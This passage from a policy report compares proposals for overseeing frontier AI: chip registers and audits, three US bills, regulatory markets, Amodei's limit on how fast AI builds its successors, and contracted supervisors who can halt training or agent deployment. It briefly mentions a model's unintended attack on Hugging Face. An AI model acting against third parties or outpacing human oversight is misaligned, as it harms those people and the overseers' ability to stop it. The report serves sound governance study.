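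The Secure Chips Agreement would give each advanced chip an identity number and record every transfer. Random audits can make such a register effective. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so they would catch the diversion about 95% of the time. But the audit would not find chips that nobody had registered. The IAEA had a similar weakness in Iraq, where it inspected declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991.

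Belfield answers three criticisms of the nuclear comparison. Some critics say governments disagree about the danger, and he replies that they already agree more than people assume and that testing will supply better evidence. Others say AI is intangible software, and he answers that training it requires costly equipment and energy. A few call the IAEA a failure, but he points to its record on safeguards and its 178 member countries.

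Belfield's second answer is the most important, and it holds only while dangerous models need huge numbers of scarce chips. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if better methods reduced the need for computing power or developers could spread training over many small sites. The agreement would also lose its main incentive once China could make enough advanced chips at home.

Under the American rule of November 2026, a Chinese company needs a licence even if it accepts safety limits, whereas Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let any country with certified regulation import the best chips. The agreement would require the United States to sell China technology that it now withholds, and China to open its largest data centres to foreign inspectors.

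## Proposals for dividing the work between governments and companies

Belfield's international agency would check whether countries enforce agreed rules, but the United States, home to most frontier developers, has no federal law on frontier models to enforce. Legislators, executives and academics have proposed several designs for such a law. The designs differ in who writes the limits, who tests the models, who can stop a release, who can overrule that decision, and what restrains the government.

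### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block a dangerous one. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, government-licensed private auditors would have looked for safety incidents at developers, and each violation would have cost a developer $1 million. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

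Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with two more Democrats and two more Republicans, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (*Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). The Foundation for American Innovation welcomed that version and said it let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. Trahan's November revision dropped the limits on new state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

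The revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. Officials could still block a dangerous model, but without a standard, much would depend on their own judgement. Critics of the Fable 5 order complained about the same thing.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model. Requiring approval matters most when the regulator is short of staff. If the regulator can review ten models a year and developers finish 15, five have to wait under a licensing law, but those five could be released before anyone had reviewed them if the law merely lets officials block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar point about OpenAI's June blueprint, arguing that a check before release works only if the agency can keep pace with every frontier release.

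The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

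The draft comes closer to a development limit than the other two bills do. The government's testing centre could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. But Congress would leave the limit itself to an agency, and a later administration could set it too loosely to restrain any company.

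The sponsors promise companies due process and say the emergency power is for a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The commerce secretary would receive that power almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the act became law.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies gave Senate leaders their minimum demands: binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act does not meet the first demand. The SAFE AI draft appears to meet all three, if the coalition accepts government evaluators as independent.

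Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, observes that Democrats take control of both houses in January, which could revive stalled legislation. The president could still veto a bill, and Maloy is the only Republican who formally supports any of the current versions.

### Government testers and licensed private ones

The SAFE AI draft relies on government testers, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on private verification organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry that would first have to be built. The case for private testers is that they can pay more than a government and that several of them can try different methods.

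The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious version of the private approach, called a regulatory market. As Mehta (2026) summarises it in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, the government would set the results it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI developers. Each regulator would choose its own methods, and the government would audit the regulators and could punish any that fell short. A private regulator could replace an outdated test within days, and officials would not need to know how to design tests.

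This works well if the government can measure results. It could count how often an image generator produces a nude of a real person, and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. Suppose a careless regulator allows a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careful one allows 0.1%. Over ten years, the careless regulator has about a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the careful one about 99%, so the government would learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about which regulator was careful. It would have to judge their methods instead, which takes much of the expertise that the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

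Competition can also reward leniency, as it can when companies choose their own auditors. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron, signed its accounts, and collapsed along with it. The paper proposes that all labs pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no lab pays its own examiners directly. A government could go further and assign a regulator to each developer, though that would remove most of the competition.

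Mehta offers a partial way to compare testers' work by counting the hours that experts spend attacking a model and giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. An hour with the model's full internals has an access weight of 1, and an hour with only the ordinary customer interface has a weight of 0.2. Mehta calls the weights placeholders and concedes that a heavily tested model is not always safer, but the method would at least show when a regulator had done very little testing.

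Mehta would also have a public coordinator collect reports from every lab. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's, and a private regulator might see only the part of the problem that involves its own client.

Massachusetts could become the first US state to require independent testing of AI models for catastrophic risk. Illinois requires an outside audit, but the Massachusetts Senate's provision covers tests of the models themselves. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the Senate added the provision to an economic development bill in July. The House had passed its version without the provision, by 148 votes to 2. Negotiators had not agreed on a text by 3 December, and the bill dies if both chambers do not pass one by 5 January.

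### Amodei's plan

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a limit on how fast AI can build its own successors, and slower development at the frontier. The government could also block risky training. Amodei still rejects a general halt, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, according to *AI*, a newsletter article on the plan (Parekh, 2026). The table shows how many generations of models a company could complete in a year if it started each one only after the wait ended.

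| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The wait has little effect while a generation takes half a year. If AI cut that to a week, a 90-day wait would reduce 52 generations a year to about four, while Anthropic's 14-day version would still allow 17. The limit would therefore slow development most in the runaway case that Amodei fears, and companies would give up much less before then. Its weak point is the phrase "much stronger", because a developer could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, unless the law measured the total gain since the last wait.

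### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who used to lead Trump's AI policy and still advises him, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei had written in September that Anthropic often faced this accusation when it supported regulation.

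Sacks had proposed an alternative that month. He told CBS that fears of AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted to discipline companies through product liability, without a system of government approval. Constantin adds that strict liability rules take effect in the European Union on 9 December.

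Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion but 20% for a start-up with $100 million. The large developer can absorb the cost and may welcome the burden on the start-up. Another advantage of liability is that no official decides who may sell, so companies have no approval to lobby for.

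But the speed limit is an odd choice for a leading company that wants to shut out competitors, because it would delay whichever company had just built a much stronger model and give the others months to catch up. Liability alone is also limited, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Legislators can combine liability with testing before release, as the SAFE AI draft does.

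Anthropic's lobbying supports the charge better than the essay does. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. Six weeks later Amodei was publicly asking for a power to block training. He may have changed his mind, or the company may ask for more in public than it does in private. Legislators can find out by asking Anthropic to endorse a particular bill.

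A law similar to the November plan would partly answer Karpf's objection to Amodei setting the industry's pace, although Amodei would have helped write its terms.

### Publication, contract and law

Congress may take years to pass any of this, but Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a sequence of steps that a single lab could begin next week. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop it while stopping can still change the outcome. By that definition, an evaluator who can inspect the work and publish findings but cannot halt anything lacks control. They make this criticism of the evaluators Anthropic invited into the company in September.

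As a first step, a lab would publish the name of the person responsible for each important decision, such as starting a training run or letting agents work outside a test environment, and a record of who objected beforehand. It would also state who can stop such a decision and whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. For each new model, it would publish how long the model took to build, how long an independent team needed to check it, and a rule for what reviewers must finish before the next step.

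Comparing the two durations can show that a backlog is growing. Suppose a lab finishes a model every 60 days and one team of reviewers needs 90 days for each. When the lab finishes its fourth model, on day 240, the reviewers have just finished their second, so two models have had no review. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the public to see when unanswered questions about one model are carried over into the next, though they do not think that checking must always be faster than building.

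The second step is a contract that would give an outsider, called a supervisor, the power to stop certain actions. The supervisor would work inside the lab but not report to its chief executive. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could stop a training run above a set amount of computing power, the release of a model above a set capability, or the use of agents outside a test environment. These powers would take effect only once a set number of labs had signed, so that no lab had to hold back alone.

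The last step is legislation, because a lab can leave a contract when it has most to lose by staying. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that durable oversight will require licences, compulsory reporting and penalties. Until those are in place, insurers, cloud providers and customers could refuse to deal with a lab that has no supervisor.

They support this order with history. New York's banks policed one another through a shared clearing house long before any American central bank existed. The clearing house inspected members when rumours spread about them, published its findings, and could suspend or expel a bank that did badly. Statutes later took over this work. The paper lists 50 older checks, from referees to ship quarantines, and finds that nearly all began as one rule that somebody adopted without waiting for everyone else. The list is weak evidence, though, because it includes well-known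 rules that lasted and leaves out voluntary ones that disappeared before any law replaced them. Three of the four researchers also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

Publishing takes little effort, and the paper predicts that much of what labs publish will be fluent and impossible to check. Publication would still be useful after an accident, because a company that had named the person who overrode a warning could not claim that nobody knew about it.

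### How the designs answer the same questions

The table compares the designs. For the federal proposals, its entries on overruling a decision are based on general American law, under which a president can dismiss a commerce secretary and courts can review an agency's orders.

| Design | Who writes the limit | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Who can overrule | What restrains the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
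| FRONTIER Act, November version | No binding federal standards | Private verifiers | Federal government | President; courts | Courts |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | Private verifiers | Federal regulator, by refusing approval | President; courts | Courts |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Federal government | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | President; courts | Courts; the promised due process |
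| Amodei's plan | Congress | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Federal government | President; courts | Courts |
| Regulatory market | Government sets goals; private regulators set methods | Licensed private regulators | The private regulator, if its licence allows | The licensing authority | Officials' distance from single cases |
| Supervisor under contract | The labs and an independent body | The supervisor's team | The supervisor | The independent body | Nothing in the contract |

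The bills describe in considerable detail how to stop a company, but they are less useful if the official who can stop a model does not want to.

### One disputed model under two designs

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model helps novices complete a harmless task resembling weapons work. The company replies that the novices had biology degrees and would have completed it without the model. The minister responsible, the commerce secretary, wants the model on sale before a foreign rival releases its own.

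The SAFE AI draft works as a check on a company acting alone. The evaluator works for the government, so the company cannot dismiss her or cut off her access. If the model fails a binding safety standard, the company cannot go ahead just because it disagrees. It has to run a better trial, add safeguards, or persuade the department or a court that the evaluator was wrong.

This arrangement fails when the secretary takes the company's side, because the evaluator's own department decides whether to block the release. The secretary could accept the complaint about the biology degrees, order a new trial and let the model go on sale in the meantime. The company could sue if the secretary blocked the model, but members of the public would struggle to sue if the secretary did nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not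 to enforce the law. Congress could change that for AI by requiring the secretary to block a model that fails, and by letting state attorneys general sue if the secretary doesn't.

Under a supervisor's contract, the evaluator belongs to an independent team. The supervisor orders a short stop, the company appeals, and the independent body hears the argument about the novices. If the body sides with the evaluator, it extends the stop. The secretary has no part in this procedure and cannot formally lift the stop.

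But the company can leave the contract. If early release is worth $400 million and leaving costs $50 million, a company that cares only about money will leave. Insurers and cloud providers might then refuse to work with it, which could make leaving expensive enough that the company stays. They would probably be less willing to refuse if the secretary had publicly called the model safe. The secretary could also remind the company what export controls did to Fable 5.

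So the two designs fail when the company and the government both want a model released. A private supervisor with a statutory power to stop models would be harder to bypass, since the company could not withdraw and the secretary could not order the release. But the supervisor would still have to be willing to use that power. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

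States offer another defence because none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. California could forbid the sale of a model that fails the federal standard, regardless of the secretary's view. The company would then have to fix the model or give up a very large market.

If the secretary wanted to block a harmless model to punish its developer, the SAFE AI draft would protect the developer better than a contract between labs would. The developer could challenge the order in court under the draft, whereas the contract does not bind the government.

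### Limits on the government's own use of AI

The designs above mainly cover what developers may do, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the government may do with a model once it has one. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, written on the eve of Hegseth's deadline, Castro (2026) argued that a cabinet secretary and a chief executive should not settle that question between themselves. Castro works for a think tank with corporate supporters, but also argues that a firm's ethical commitments cannot replace public policy. Castro wants Congress to set the boundaries and the Pentagon to publish detailed rules on human control and auditing.

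The bills that would write Anthropic's two exceptions into law face the drafting problems of any red line. The surveillance exception is probably easier to draft. A law could require agencies to get a court order before using AI to turn purchased location records into profiles of people in the United States. An inspector could sample logs of officials' requests to the model, and a court could order an agency to delete an unlawful profile. Castro regards limits on domestic surveillance as an established democratic principle, but thinks reasonable people can disagree about autonomous weapons. A law on weapons might require a named officer to approve each target, and legislators would then have to decide whether to exempt missile defences, which have only seconds to react.

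Neither law would work unless Congress knew which systems existed. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that every military programme using frontier AI keep a record of its important decisions. Officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence. Congress could make keeping the record a condition of the programme's budget, so legislators could enforce the requirement without relying on a court.

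A separate law could limit how the government punishes suppliers. The two courts that ruled on Anthropic reached different results partly because they applied different definitions of a supply chain risk. Congress could adopt a single definition that requires hidden or hostile conduct, so that a company that states its conditions openly would not qualify. It could also require notice and a hearing before any exclusion, with a short exception for emergencies. The Pentagon would object, correctly, that a careless supplier can be as dangerous as a hostile one, but it could still reject a careless supplier's product under ordinary purchasing rules without designating the company a supply chain risk.

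Firms that decline a contract also need protection from less formal retaliation. Castro compares a supplier's conditions to the safety limits that aerospace contractors routinely set, and warns that if the government will buy only unrestricted models, some companies will leave the market and others will weaken their safeguards. Congress could let an agency end a contract and buy elsewhere, but forbid it to interfere with the company's business with other customers. The motive for a sanction is hard to prove, so the law could borrow a rule from whistleblower cases. Under that rule, if a sanction followed soon after a refusal, the government would have to show that it would have imposed the sanction anyway.

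Congress would also have to decide what happens in a real emergency. The Defense Production Act lets a president put defence orders ahead of a company's other business, and giving companies a blanket right to refuse would conflict with it. Castro argues that the act is for mobilising industry and should not be used to force a company to accept terms it has rejected. An amendment could keep the government's power to demand a product but require a vote of Congress before it could order a developer to remove a model's safeguards.
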